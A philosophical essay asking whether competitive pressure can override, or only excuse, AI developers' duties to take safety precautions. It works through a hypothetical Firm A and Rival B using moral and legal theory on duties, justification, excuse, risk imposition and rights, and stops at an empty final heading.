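# Competitive pressure and AI developers' safety duties: can it override them, or only excuse a breach?

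## The question, its terms and a worked case

Companies that build advanced AI systems compete to release more capable models first, and most safety precautions slow them down. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or repairing a fault may take weeks or months, during which a rival can win the developer's customers. The people an accident would hurt are often neither customers nor shareholders, so the company does not bear all the harm that skipping a precaution can cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind those that prioritize speed.

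Developers therefore make a familiar plea, that they would have taken the precaution but their rivals left them no choice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered a version of it in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outran safety research. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

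A company that says it had "no choice" might mean that it did nothing wrong, or that it did wrong and hopes for leniency. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences.

### Firm A and Rival B

In a hypothetical case, two rival developers, Firm A and Firm B, have comparable models. Firm A can release now, with a 2% chance of an accident that gravely harms people outside the firm, or spend three months on a safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.2%. Firm B will release without the safeguard whatever Firm A does, with a 3% chance of such an accident. The numbers are invented, and no real developer has estimates this precise.

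Suppose the two risks are independent. If Firm A releases now, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or 4.94%. If it waits, the chance is 1 − (0.998 × 0.97), or 3.19%. Waiting therefore reduces the risk to outsiders by about 1.75 percentage points, more than a third of the total. But however safe Firm A makes its own model, the total cannot fall below 3%, because that much risk comes from Rival B. If Firm A releases now, its critics will point to the risk it could have removed, and its defenders will answer that Rival B's 3% would have remained.

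Firm A releases now. Asked why, it points to Rival B.

### The terms

A *duty* is something morality requires of a person or organisation. A builder who digs a trench across a pavement has a duty to fence it, because someone may fall in. A developer's *safety duty* is its moral duty to take precautions against serious harm to people outside the firm.

*Breach* means failing to do what the duty requires, whether or not the failure is justified or excused. If the builder goes home and leaves the trench open, he has breached his duty even if nobody falls in. Likewise, if Firm A's duty requires the safeguard, Firm A breaches that duty on the day it releases the model without the safeguard, even though there is a 98% chance that the model harms nobody.

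A *pro tanto duty* has real weight, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) imagines that she has promised to meet a student at four o'clock when her child suddenly falls ill. The promise still counts for something, but the child's illness counts for more. The idea owes most to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who spoke of "prima facie" duties. His *What Makes Right Actions Right* defines an act as a prima facie duty if it would be a duty proper were it not also an act of some other morally significant kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross disliked the label because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist.

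To *override* a duty is to outweigh it, so that acting against it is permissible, as caring for the sick child overrides keeping the appointment. How much heavier the competing reason must be depends on the duty. Ross thought the duty not to injure people was weightier than the duty to do good. On his view, harming someone is justified only if the good very substantially outweighs the harm. If exposing strangers to a 2% risk falls under the duty not to injure, Firm A needs much more than a small net gain to justify early release.

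Citing one strong reason is not enough to show that an act is permissible. A parent may miss an appointment with a student to care for a sick child, but perhaps not a night shift as the only nurse on a ward. An act has an *all-things-considered permission* if it is permissible once every relevant reason has been counted. For Firm A, those reasons would have to include the risk to outsiders, what Rival B is about to do, and any less demanding precaution that Firm A could have finished in two weeks.

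A *justification* is a defence showing that the act was not wrong in the circumstances. The legal theorist George Fletcher, in *Justification*, gives the example of someone who takes a neighbour's car without permission because it is the fastest way to get a sick child to hospital. In a similar case from Thomson, a parent crosses a corner of someone's land to reach the hospital. Thomson says the parent *infringes* the owner's right to keep people off the land but does not *violate* it, because a violation is an infringement that ought not to have happened. Firm A would offer a justification if it said that releasing early was right given Rival B, even at some risk to outsiders.

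An *excuse* removes or reduces an agent's blame for an act that was still wrong. Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, describes a grocer whom mobsters threaten with a beating unless he fires a good employee and hires one of their relatives. On the usual reading, firing the employee is still wrong, yet it seems unfair to blame the grocer. (Bruno himself questions where philosophers usually draw the line between justification and excuse.) Firm A's excuse would be that it should have built the safeguard, but nobody could fairly have expected it to when the company's survival was at stake.

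### Four answers to Firm A's plea

Fletcher analyses a criminal charge by asking three questions in order. Did the act break a valid norm? If so, was it justified? If it wasn't justified, is the defendant accountable for it? A defendant who succeeds at any stage need not go on to the next. Asking the same questions about Firm A gives four possible answers.

1. **Competition changes what the duty requires.** A doctor who treats a stranger at the roadside does not breach her duty by working without a sterile theatre, since reasonable care at a roadside does not include one. Firm A might likewise argue that reasonable care in a race does not include a three-month wait. It then denies that there was any breach.
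2. **Competition overrides the duty.** The duty did require the safeguard, but stronger reasons made it permissible to release without it.
3. **Competition only excuses the breach.** Firm A acted wrongly and deserves less blame than it otherwise would, or none.
4. **Competition does neither.** Firm A acted wrongly and its rivals' conduct does nothing for its defence.

The first answer differs from the next two because a firm that says its duty never extended to the safeguard admits no breach. In criminal law, as Ferzan (2011) points out in *Justification and Excuse*, both of those defences come after someone has admitted the offence or a court has found it. A firm can argue the first three answers in the alternative, as defendants do, but it cannot consistently hold them all at once, and "our rivals left us no choice" is vague enough to mean any of the three.

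### What depends on the answer

| If competition… | May others copy the act? | May outsiders resist it? | Does the firm deserve blame? | What does it owe afterwards? | May it plan on the plea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes the duty | Yes, in like circumstances | Not as a wrong | No | Nothing for a breach | Yes |
| overrides the duty | Yes, in like circumstances | Usually not | No | Perhaps compensation | Yes, within limits |
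| only excuses the breach | No | Yes | Less, or none | Repair | No |
| does neither | No | Yes | Yes, in full | Repair | No |

The first column follows from a point that Fletcher makes in *Excuse*. If the circumstances justify an act for one person, they justify it for anyone who knows of them, whereas an excuse applies only to the person under pressure. So an override for Firm A is an override for every developer in the same position, while an excuse for Firm A gives the others no permission. If five such firms each released with a 2% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 9.6%, against 1.0% if all five built the safeguard.

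Fletcher uses prison escapes to show that the right to resist an act depends on whether the act is justified or merely excused. Suppose an inmate breaks out to avoid a threatened assault. If the escape is justified, it is lawful and the guards have no right to stop it, but if it is merely excused, it remains wrongful and they may use reasonable force. The same reasoning applies by analogy to a regulator that seeks to block Firm A's release, a cloud provider that declines to host the model, or engineers who refuse to ship it, though none of them need use force.

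Courts dealt with both resistance and repair in two old shipping cases, which Schauer (2022) discusses in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a boat tied up at a private dock in a storm and the dock owner cast it off. The Vermont court held him responsible for the resulting damage because necessity gave the boat's owner a right to dock there. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship stayed tied up at a dock in a storm and damaged it. The Minnesota court found that the ship's owner had acted justifiably but still made him pay for the damage.

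*Vincent* is good evidence that a person can act rightly and still owe something, though the law does not follow that pattern everywhere. Schauer is puzzled that governments routinely compensate people whose land they rightly take but almost never those whose speech they rightly restrict. That is why the table includes "perhaps". Thomson thinks the person also owes something before the breach. She imagines a manufacturer who has promised 100 widgets to each of two customers and, when a supplier fails, can make only 100. She thinks the manufacturer must warn both, try to buy a release from one, and, if there is no time for that, bear at least part of the loss afterwards.

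Firm A would struggle to do any of this. It cannot ask millions of strangers to release it from a duty, and the nearest substitutes are probably public warning and insurance. As Thomson notes, nobody can compensate a person for the loss of his life.

If competitive pressure only excuses a breach, the developer is less to blame, but the breach is still wrong. The developer therefore has Ross's duty of reparation, the duty to correct a wrong one has done.

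The difference between an override and an excuse matters most when a firm plans ahead. A firm may build its schedule around an override, which permits the act, but not around an excuse. Fletcher argues that someone who breaks a norm while counting on being excused gives us a good argument against excusing him. Such a person planned the breach rather than being overwhelmed. In Fletcher's example, someone on hunger strike can hardly plead starvation as an excuse for stealing food. Similarly, if Firm A decided a year ago to drop the safeguard whenever a rival caught up, it will have trouble claiming that pressure forced the decision. Even an override has limits here, since Thomson holds people at fault when they carelessly create the conflict that stops them from honouring a claim. A firm that announces a launch date before scheduling the safety work seems to be at fault in this way.

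### Two kinds of loss

When Firm A points to Rival B, it could mean either of two losses. The first is a competitive loss, which could be three months' revenue, its rank among developers, or in the extreme the firm itself. The second is a loss of influence over safety. Firm A may believe that it is the more careful developer, and that if it falls behind, less careful ones will shape what happens next and make the world less safe. Similarly, a taxi driver might speed to avoid missing a fare or because her passenger is bleeding. The danger to pedestrians is the same in both cases, but she would need a different defence for each.

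Commercial loss falls mostly on the firm, its staff and its investors. It could support the first answer, if what a duty requires depends partly on what the precaution costs. Ruin, at least, could also support an excuse, because people give in to threats of that sort. Commercial loss is less promising as an override, because Firm A would have to maintain that its losses outweigh the physical safety of strangers. Perhaps they could in some cases, for example if many patients relied on a product that would disappear with the company, but then the argument would rest mostly on the harm to those patients.

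Loss of influence, by contrast, concerns harm to outsiders, so it fits a *lesser-evil justification*, the claim that a harmful act is permissible because it prevents substantially greater harm. It makes a poor excuse, because a board that calmly concludes that early release is best for everyone is not claiming that pressure overcame its judgement.

Firm A's case illustrates how much a developer making such a claim has to show. Waiting lowers the risk to outsiders by about 1.75 percentage points. The delay would cancel that reduction if it raised the chance of an accident from Rival B's model from 3% to about 4.75%, and a lesser-evil justification would require a larger increase than that. As the case stands, Rival B's figure is 3% whether or not Firm A waits. Firm A would have to add some further fact, for instance that regulators listen only to the leading developer, or that Rival B's next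 model will be far more dangerous if Firm A loses its lead.

Anthropic made both a weaker and a stronger form of the claim in 2026. The weaker came from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who said that stopping training alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). The stronger is in its policy document, quoted by PC Gamer, which says that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". If a pause would merely be useless, that removes a reason for pausing, but an override needs a weighty reason for imposing risk on anyone, and uselessness alone does not supply one. Lawfare also quotes the company as saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is", and how bad that would be depends on who takes over.

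One delay can threaten both losses. Fortune also describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to go public in the same year, so a developer worried about its influence may also be thinking of its investors. On Fletcher's account of justification, the motive matters. He imagines a patient who hits a physician out of anger over the fee, unaware that the physician was about to kill him with an injection of air. The blow saved the patient's life, but it was not justified, because he did not act on the fact that would have justified it. Not everyone will accept that as a test of moral permissibility. If it is right, and Firm A released early to protect its revenue and only later thought of the safety argument, that argument cannot justify the release.

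Another difficulty is that Firm A may have good grounds for believing that delay would make the world less safe and still be wrong. Fletcher would at most excuse the firm, while Baron (2005), in *Justifications and excuses*, defends the view that a reasonable belief can justify an act even if the belief is false.

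## What a safety duty requires and where cost enters it

The safeguard would delay Firm A by three months. Whether this helps its defence depends on how the delay relates to the duty. The delay could limit what the duty requires, or prevent a duty from arising at all. It could weigh against a duty that Firm A admits it has. Or the duty could give Firm A no right to take the delay into account.

### Where cost can enter

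Cost helps determine what some duties require. A restaurant owes its customers reasonable care about allergies, which means keeping a separate knife for nuts but probably doesn't mean building a second kitchen. Courts reason similarly when they weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If Firm A's duty is to take reasonable care, the three months its safeguard would take help determine whether the duty requires it, and the duty would not require a safeguard that took thirty years.

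But the delay uses up engineers' time, which it would do in any market. It also sends customers to Rival B, which happens only because Rival B isn't waiting. If a standard of reasonable care counted those lost customers, Rival B could lower what Firm A owes to strangers by being careless, and Firm A's lower standard would then lower Rival B's. It is hard to see why people with no part in the race should lose protection this way. Perhaps lost customers should count in the extreme case, where the precaution would close the firm. Even then, the firm should arguably stop the risky activity, just as a restaurant that can't afford a second knife should stop serving nuts.

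How burdensome a duty would be can also affect whether it exists at all. In *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas argues that people's interests give rise to rights, but only when those interests are important enough to justify placing duties on others. Whether they are depends partly on whether others can fulfil the duty and how heavily it would burden them. A patient with kidney failure has a very strong interest in getting a kidney, yet most people think no stranger has a duty to give him one.

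Tasioulas is writing about rights that everyone has in a given period of history, so the relevant burden is the one on duty-bearers generally. Firm A therefore couldn't cite its own bad quarter. It would have to argue that three months is too much to ask of any developer to cut a risk of grave harm from 2% to 0.2%, which seems implausible when drug companies spend years on trials. The threshold is a better objection to a demand for zero risk, which no developer could meet without closing.

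Once a duty exists, cost might still outweigh it. Ross's prima facie duties can outweigh one another, but his theory gives self-interest little room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, Ross holds that people must produce as much good as they can whenever this violates no negative duty, such as the duties not to kill or lie, with no extra allowance for their own sacrifices. On this view, Firm A's losses matter as losses to the people who bear them, and count no more than anyone else's. They must also be weighed against the duty not to injure, which Ross thinks is especially weighty.

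Finally, a duty may exclude cost as a reason. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an *exclusionary reason*. He imagines a man, Colin, who has promised his wife to decide about their son's schooling by the son's interests alone. Colin wants to leave his job to write a book, but paying for an expensive school would force him to stay. However strong his wish to write is, the promise doesn't have to outweigh it, because the promise excludes it from the decision. Similarly, a judge should ignore the damage that acquitting an unpopular defendant may do to her career, however much her career matters to her.

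A safety duty might exclude Firm A's revenue in the same way. One argument for this is that if the cost of the safeguard was already considered in deciding that three months was a reasonable thing to ask, Firm A counts it twice by raising it again on release day. Raz argues similarly that the instructions of a legitimate authority already reflect certain reasons, so people who add those reasons back in count them twice.

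An exclusion covers only some reasons, unlike an absolute right, which no competing reason can override. Colin's promise excludes his own ambitions, but it wouldn't stop him from leaving a school meeting to help someone having a heart attack. Likewise, a duty that excluded Firm A's revenue could leave the firm free to argue that delay would put more lives at risk from Rival B. The difficulty is in showing that a developer's duty excludes commercial reasons. Colin made a promise, and a developer that has publicly committed itself to a safeguard "regardless of commercial pressure" has done something similar. For a developer that has promised nothing, the case for exclusion rests on the double-counting argument and on the idea that a firm is a poor judge of strangers' safety when its own money is at stake.

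### What may override a duty, and what it may cost to fulfil

People often talk as if a duty had a single strength, so that anything strong enough to beat it would have to be at least as strong as anything else that beats it. Frances Kamm argued against this in *Supererogation and Obligation* (1985). (An act is *supererogatory* if it is good but goes beyond what duty requires.)

In her main example, someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and then discovers that she could save a stranger's life by giving up a kidney. Three things seem true:

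- She may keep her kidney and do nothing, since the donation is supererogatory.
- She may donate the kidney and miss the lunch.
- She may not miss the lunch in order to do nothing.

If permissibility were transitive, these judgements would be inconsistent. She may do nothing rather than donate a kidney, and she may donate rather than keep her lunch promise, so it would follow that she may do nothing rather than keep the promise. Kamm answers by separating which acts may take precedence over a duty from how much the agent must bear to carry it out. Saving a stranger's life may take precedence over the lunch, although nobody has to give up a kidney to do it. She still has to keep the promise when nothing more important is going on, even if keeping it is a nuisance.

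A bodyguard is an even clearer case. She must take risks for her client that she needn't take for a passer-by. That doesn't mean her duty to the client always outweighs other people's needs. She could perhaps leave her post for a minute to pull twenty people out of a fire.

Now suppose Firm A's model is already on sale without the safeguard. Its engineers have three months free, and an epidemic breaks out. They could finish the safeguard, help hospitals without pay, or build a new product to sell. Firm A may be free to build the product if its only alternative is the unpaid work, because that work is charity. If enough lives are at stake, it may also send the engineers to the hospitals before they finish the safeguard. But these two permissions, even together, don't allow it to put the product ahead of the safeguard.

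A developer makes this mistake when it reasons that because safety duties yield to important goals, and nobody could require it to ruin itself for those goals, its own survival must be important enough to override a safety duty. Critics can make the opposite mistake by assuming that if Firm A must go bankrupt rather than endanger strangers for its own benefit, nothing can override the duty. Preventing a much larger danger to strangers might still override it.

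Kamm's example is an imperfect guide to Firm A, because going to lunch requires no more sacrifice from her character than doing nothing, whereas the safeguard costs Firm A much more than leaving it out. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, thinks the lack of extra sacrifice explains the original case. In his version, the rescuer would lose both arms holding up a collapsing building. She has a special permission to avoid losing her arms, which allows her to stay out of the building but doesn't excuse her from lunch, where her arms aren't at risk. If this explanation were complete, Firm A could reply that its safeguard does require a sacrifice. But Kamm makes the stronger claim that a promise can bind someone even when keeping it requires more sacrifice than doing nothing.

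Muñoz also discusses a case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey that is closer to Firm A's, because respecting a stranger means giving up a car. Someone could beat up the stranger, Roy, take his money and either buy a car or give the money to a charity that would save ten lives. Dorsey's intuition is that a person may choose a car over a donation, and may rob Roy to save ten lives, but may not rob Roy to get a car. Muñoz points out that these verdicts make sense if a person's own interests count against a duty to do good but don't permit him to violate someone's rights. He doesn't insist that everyone accept this view. If it is right, the size of Firm A's loss matters less than whether a 2% chance of an accident infringes anyone's rights.

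### Duties about risk

Roy will certainly get hurt, whereas the people near Firm A's model will probably be fine. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, asks how imposing a risk can infringe rights when a risk is only a possible harm. If rights covered only actual harm, Firm A would infringe nobody's rights unless the accident happened. A drunk driver who got home safely would also have infringed no one's rights, so the right would give him no guidance while he was deciding whether to drive.

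The opposite answer is that everyone has a right against all risk. That would forbid even sober driving, since every driver has some chance of killing a pedestrian. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two replies to this objection. The first is that risks below some threshold infringe no right. The second is that all such risks infringe rights, but some infringements are permissible and create a duty to compensate. Holm finds serious practical problems with both replies and concludes that the objection looks fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

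As Cullity (2009) explains in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, the worry about paralysis can arise from modest principles, even if we don't treat every tiny risk as an outrage. It seems reasonable to accept a small restriction on your own freedom to spare someone else a great one. But polluting cars keep people who are very sensitive to fumes at home, and crowded streets do the same to people who hate crowds. Someone who accepted every small restriction that would help such people would have very little freedom left. Developers face a version of this problem, and it may be their best argument about what the duty requires. There is always another test to run, each seems a small burden compared with a catastrophe, and a firm that ran them all would never release anything. So a duty to take every precaution whose burden is small compared with the harm can't be right as it stands.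 But Firm A's safeguard cuts its own risk by nine tenths, and a firm can refuse to run a four-hundredth test without refusing a safeguard like that.

Cost-benefit analysis avoids paralysis by comparing total costs with total benefits. In professional risk analysis, "risk" often means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be, according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage. The safeguard lowers Firm A's own chance of causing one by 1.8 percentage points, so it reduces the expected damage by $180 million. If three months' delay destroyed $200 million of value, Firm A should release now under a pure cost-benefit test.

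This test might help Firm A less than it hopes. If $150 million of the $200 million simply moved to Rival B, society as a whole would lose only $50 million, and Firm A would have to wait under the test. More seriously, if the market grew and the value at stake were ten times as great, the test could make the safeguard optional even though the danger was the same. The people at risk would be exactly as exposed as before and might receive none of the money.

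Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) organise their survey of the field, *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, around this difficulty. Individual rights against risk threaten to stop nearly all activity, while adding up total costs and benefits can justify grossly unfair distributions of both. Applied to Firm A, their framing raises the question of who benefits from early release and who bears the risk, which the $180 million figure leaves out.

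A risk threshold looks like the simplest compromise. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that most people would reject driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but accept a 1 in 1 billion chance. Firm A's 2% risk, or 1 in 50, is much closer to the chance they would reject.

Firm A could object that 1 in 50 is the chance of harming somebody, and that each person faces a far smaller risk. If the accident would harm 1,000 people out of 8 billion, and anyone might be among them, each person's chance is about 1 in 400 million. *Contractualists*, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, disagree about which number matters. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* describes *ex ante* and *ex post* versions of the theory. Roughly, the ex ante version considers each person's prospects beforehand, when nobody has much to complain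 about, and the ex post version considers the complaints of those who eventually get hurt. The individual risk can't be all that matters, because then the same 1,000 victims would matter half as much in a world with twice the population.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers letting people cross one another's boundaries if they pay full compensation. One problem he raises is that people may fear an act even when they know its victims will be compensated. Firm A would at least need enough money or insurance to pay everyone it might injure.

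Nozick also asks what people owe someone when they ban his dangerous activity. If they stop a person with epilepsy from driving, they gain safety by taking away something that most people are free to do, so they should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. Nozick doesn't mean this to cover someone who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers, or a manufacturer who wants to use an especially dangerous process. On this view, a regulator that made Firm A wait would probably owe it nothing, because Firm A would lose only the option of selling its model without the safeguard.

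Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk. He thinks this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition, at least for people who use the roads, because each driver endangers the others and they all get to travel.

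The answer then depends largely on which system Firm A belongs to. If the system is AI development as a whole, many outsiders may gain more from new medicines and cheaper services than they lose in safety. If it is the practice of dropping safeguards when a rival does, outsiders get the same products three months earlier but face a larger risk, and Firm A would have to show that this trade is good for them. The narrower description seems fairer, because the safeguard is what Firm A wants to leave out. If Hansson's condition requires the system to benefit every outsider, a few who get nothing from AI could block any release, which would bring back the problem of paralysis.

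Firm A might try to offset the risk of releasing early by reducing a risk elsewhere. Suppose it pays for a repair that cuts Rival B's risk from 3% to 1.2%. The chance of at least one accident is then 3.18%, almost exactly what it would have been if Firm A had waited. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity conclude that pairing a risky act with one that removes an equal risk sometimes, but not always, makes the whole course of conduct permissible. It would presumably matter whether the people protected were the same people put at risk, since a repair that protected hospitals in one country would do little for the people whom Firm A's model endangered in another.

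### Personal prerogatives

Firm A could also be defended on the ground that morality lets everyone care somewhat more about their own affairs. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler called this permission an *agent-centred prerogative*. In his version, a person may give her own good more weight than other people's, perhaps up to ten times as much. She could then keep something worth one unit to her even if giving it up would bring strangers nine units, but not if it would bring them eleven. She may also choose to give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the prerogative is personal, so if either she or two strangers must die, she may save herself, but a third party who can save only her or the strangers must save the strangers.

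Scheffler defended the prerogative by pointing out that people see the world from a personal point of view, where their own projects matter more because they are theirs. Others say that a person's body and time wouldn't belong to her if she had to surrender them whenever someone else would benefit slightly more.

The prerogative becomes a problem when it is applied to a duty not to harm. Shelly Kagan objected that Scheffler's multiplier would let people cause harm for their own benefit as readily as allow it. Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, gives the example of killing a rich uncle whom one dislikes. Refraining may cost the nephew a fortune, far more than most charities ask of anyone, yet hardly anybody thinks the duty not to kill is too demanding for him.

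Sobel uses this to question complaints about demanding duties in general. Suppose Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die without one of them. People say that requiring Joe to give up a kidney asks too much of him, but Sally could answer that letting him keep it asks even more of her. Sobel thinks her answer fails only if costs that morality requires people to bear matter more than costs it merely allows them to suffer, so the complaint depends on that distinction and can't be used to support it. Firm A should therefore be careful about saying that requiring the safeguard asks too much. The people its accident would injure could say the same about letting it go without the safeguard, and Firm A, unlike Joe, can't reply that it is merely declining to help.

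Even if Firm A describes the missing safeguard as an omission, leaving it out is more than a failure to aid. Firm A releases the model, and the safeguard is part of releasing it carefully, just as braking is part of driving carefully. A driver who fails to brake has done more than fail to aid the pedestrian. If Firm A declined to pay for repairs to Rival B's model, that would be a failure to aid, and a prerogative might well cover it.

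Philosophers disagree about how far costs to the agent count against duties not to harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views. The first is that these costs count but are seldom enough to justify doing harm. For example, if intentionally killing an innocent person is permissible only when it saves 100 strangers, someone might be permitted to kill to save 90 people if she is one of them. The second is that the costs don't count at all. The third is that they count against only some of these duties. Some supporters of this view think a person may turn a runaway trolley away from herself even though it will kill a bystander, but may not throw an innocent person in front of it.

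The trolley case is the most useful one for Firm A because the firm does not want to use outsiders as a means to anything, and any harm to them would be a side effect. But the person on the track is about to die, while Firm A mostly stands to lose money.

### Whether a company has a prerogative

The usual arguments for prerogatives are about individual people. A company has no body, and it isn't obvious that it has a personal point of view in Scheffler's sense. It has plans, but they can fail without anyone's life going worse. If a company matters morally, it is probably because of the people whose lives depend on it.

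The best argument for a corporate prerogative therefore starts with the shareholders who put their savings into Firm A and the employees who put years of work into it. Each of them may favour his own interests, and it isn't clear why they should lose that permission by acting together. Perhaps they keep it in matters of aid. An accountant needn't give a client's money to famine relief just because the client could afford it, and Firm A's managers can similarly decline to give away the shareholders' money.

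An agent may not do something for her clients that they may not do themselves. If a shareholder may not expose strangers to a 2% chance of grave harm to protect his savings, he may not hire a board to do it for him. The board may have special duties to shareholders, which give it reasons that other people lack, but those duties don't permit it to impose the risk. Similarly, a trustee has special duties to the child whose money she manages, but she may not steal to increase it.

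The case for letting a firm avoid a loss is also weaker when the loss is spread across many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that prerogatives grow stronger as the stakes rise. On this view, someone might be free to avoid a headache only if others would gain less than five times what she would lose, but free to keep her legs even if others would gain almost twenty or thirty times what she would lose. Suppose that waiting would cost Firm A $1 billion and that a million people own equal shares. Each of them would lose $1,000. If the board treated the loss as if it would ruin one person, it would be claiming a prerogative that none of its shareholders has.

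Losses to staff and customers can be more serious. An engineer may lose her job, and a patient may lose a service he relies on. These losses give Firm A good reason to care about its survival, but they fall on other people, so they should be weighed against the harm to outsiders and given no extra weight. Some of these losses would also be smaller than they look, since Rival B might hire the engineer and serve the patient.

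The engineer does have a prerogative of her own. If she would lose her home by resigning over the missing safeguard, she may not have to resign, at least if someone else would carry on her work. Her prerogative doesn't extend to the board, because the board decides whether to release the model.

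## Rights that hold whatever they cost

The people whom Firm A's model might injure could say that they have a right to their safety, and that no company's losses can cancel it. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. People have a right that others not expose them to grave danger.
2. Commercial loss to somebody else cannot defeat that right.
3. What a developer loses when a rival gets ahead is commercial.
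4. Therefore competition cannot override a developer's safety duty.

The conclusion also assumes that people's right entitles them to the safeguard, which links the right to the duty. That assumption seems fair for a safeguard that cuts a grave risk by nine tenths.

The third premise is true of revenue, market share and the company's survival, but not of influence over safety, so the argument can defeat only Firm A's appeal to commercial losses. Whether a worse developer would take Firm A's place, and whether preventing that could justify early release, is a separate dispute. But some philosophers think certain rights hold even against reasons of that kind. If they are right, critics of Firm A don't need the third premise.

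### Whether there is a right against danger

Thomson doubts that the right in the first premise exists. A right against every risk would bring back the problem of paralysis, and she doesn't think a right against only high risks solves it. She imagines a man who clears his land by throwing a log onto the public highway, where a walker luckily sees it in time. The log might have caused a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so we can't decide whether the risk was high from the size and probability of a single harm.

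In another of Thomson's cases, someone plays Russian roulette on a man called Smith. The gun doesn't fire, and Smith never finds out. She thinks this was wrong because the player imposed a high risk of death on Smith and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. Her explanation doesn't mention a right.

This explanation helps Firm A. If early release infringes no right, theories that give rights special force don't apply to it, and Firm A can argue that competition from Rival B is the kind of circumstance that makes a risk permissible. Critics can instead start from the right not to be harmed by others, which Thomson accepts and thinks people can infringe through no fault of their own. Firm A would then be taking a 2% chance of infringing that right for everyone the accident hurt. The right would give little protection if others could risk infringing it whenever they stood to gain,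 so this premise probably gives critics most of what they wanted.

### What money cannot outweigh

The second premise is much more plausible if it lets cost help set the standard of care and only rules out counting cost again as a reason to fall below that standard. Hauliers put lorries on the road for profit, and every year lorries kill people. Few would say that a haulier violated a victim's rights if the driver was careful and the brakes worked, so the premise looks false if it rules out any weighing of cost. But a haulier that leaves worn brakes in place because a competitor delivers faster is counting cost twice, since cost already helped to set the standard that requires working brakes.

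The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). In a card game, the two of trumps beats the ace of any other suit. Similarly, a government can't silence someone who has a right to speak merely because the public would be slightly happier overall. But Dworkin thought a government might override a right to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe. If it could also override a right for a clear and major public benefit, he thought, that right would not be among the most important.

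Dworkin was writing about governments, but it would be odd if a company could do to people for its shareholders what a state couldn't do for the whole public. If physical safety is among the most important rights, the jobs and growth that early release might bring don't override it, though the need to prevent a catastrophe might, if Firm A could prevent it.

Nozick's version is stricter. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he treats rights as *side constraints*, which are limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing violations of rights. He imagines a mob that will kill people and burn part of a town unless someone punishes an innocent man for the crime that enraged it. Punishing him would mean fewer violations overall, but a side constraint forbids it because he has only one life and nobody may sacrifice it to reduce the total. On this view, if early release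 violates the rights of the people it endangers, Firm A can't defend it by showing that it protects more people from Rival B. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

The philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that at least one right doesn't give way even then. *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of Pomona College course notes, describes his main example, in which terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, because of what he calls the *principle of the intervening action*. Under this principle, a person isn't morally responsible for a harm if their conduct leads to it only because someone else then acts, knowing the circumstances and either intending the harm or causing it recklessly. The terrorists would be responsible for the deaths in the city,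 so their threat doesn't change Abrams's duty to his mother.

Gewirth's absolute right wouldn't itself protect anyone from Firm A, because it protects innocent people only from being the intended victims of a plan to kill, and Firm A doesn't intend to hurt anybody. His principle of the intervening action is more useful to critics because it covers recklessness. If Firm A waits and Rival B recklessly releases a dangerous model, any resulting accident is Rival B's responsibility, and Firm A can't count it as a reason not to wait.

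The principle seems too broad. *Gewirth's absolutism*, a paper from Pomona College, points out that it applies to all actions, including those that violate nobody's rights. The paper tests the principle on a much less important demand. Suppose the terrorists wanted only Abrams's umbrella. If he refused and they blew up the city, the principle would still clear him of responsibility, though he would surely have done something terrible. Likewise, if Firm A could prevent Rival B's accident with a phone call, it could hardly refuse on the ground that the accident would be Rival B's doing.

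Thomson suggests a different limit, on adding up small gains. It allows infringing someone's right for other people's benefit only if the gain to at least one of them would be enough on its own. It may be permissible to kick a man to save someone's life, but not to give a million people a small satisfaction each. She admits that this view is very strong, since it also forbids killing one person to save billions, and she doesn't rely on it in later arguments. But she thinks every plausible view needs some such limit, because nobody may kill a person to spare billions of others a minor headache.

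A limit of this kind weakens a company's case when its losses are spread over a million shareholders, because no single shareholder loses enough to justify putting a stranger's life at risk. Firm A would have a stronger case if it could identify one patient who will die without its product.

Dworkin, Nozick, Gewirth and Thomson disagree about what to do in a catastrophe, but none gives critics reason to worry about Firm A's revenue. The second premise can therefore be true even if no right is absolute, though whether any right is absolute does matter to the plea about safety.

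### Objections to absolute rights

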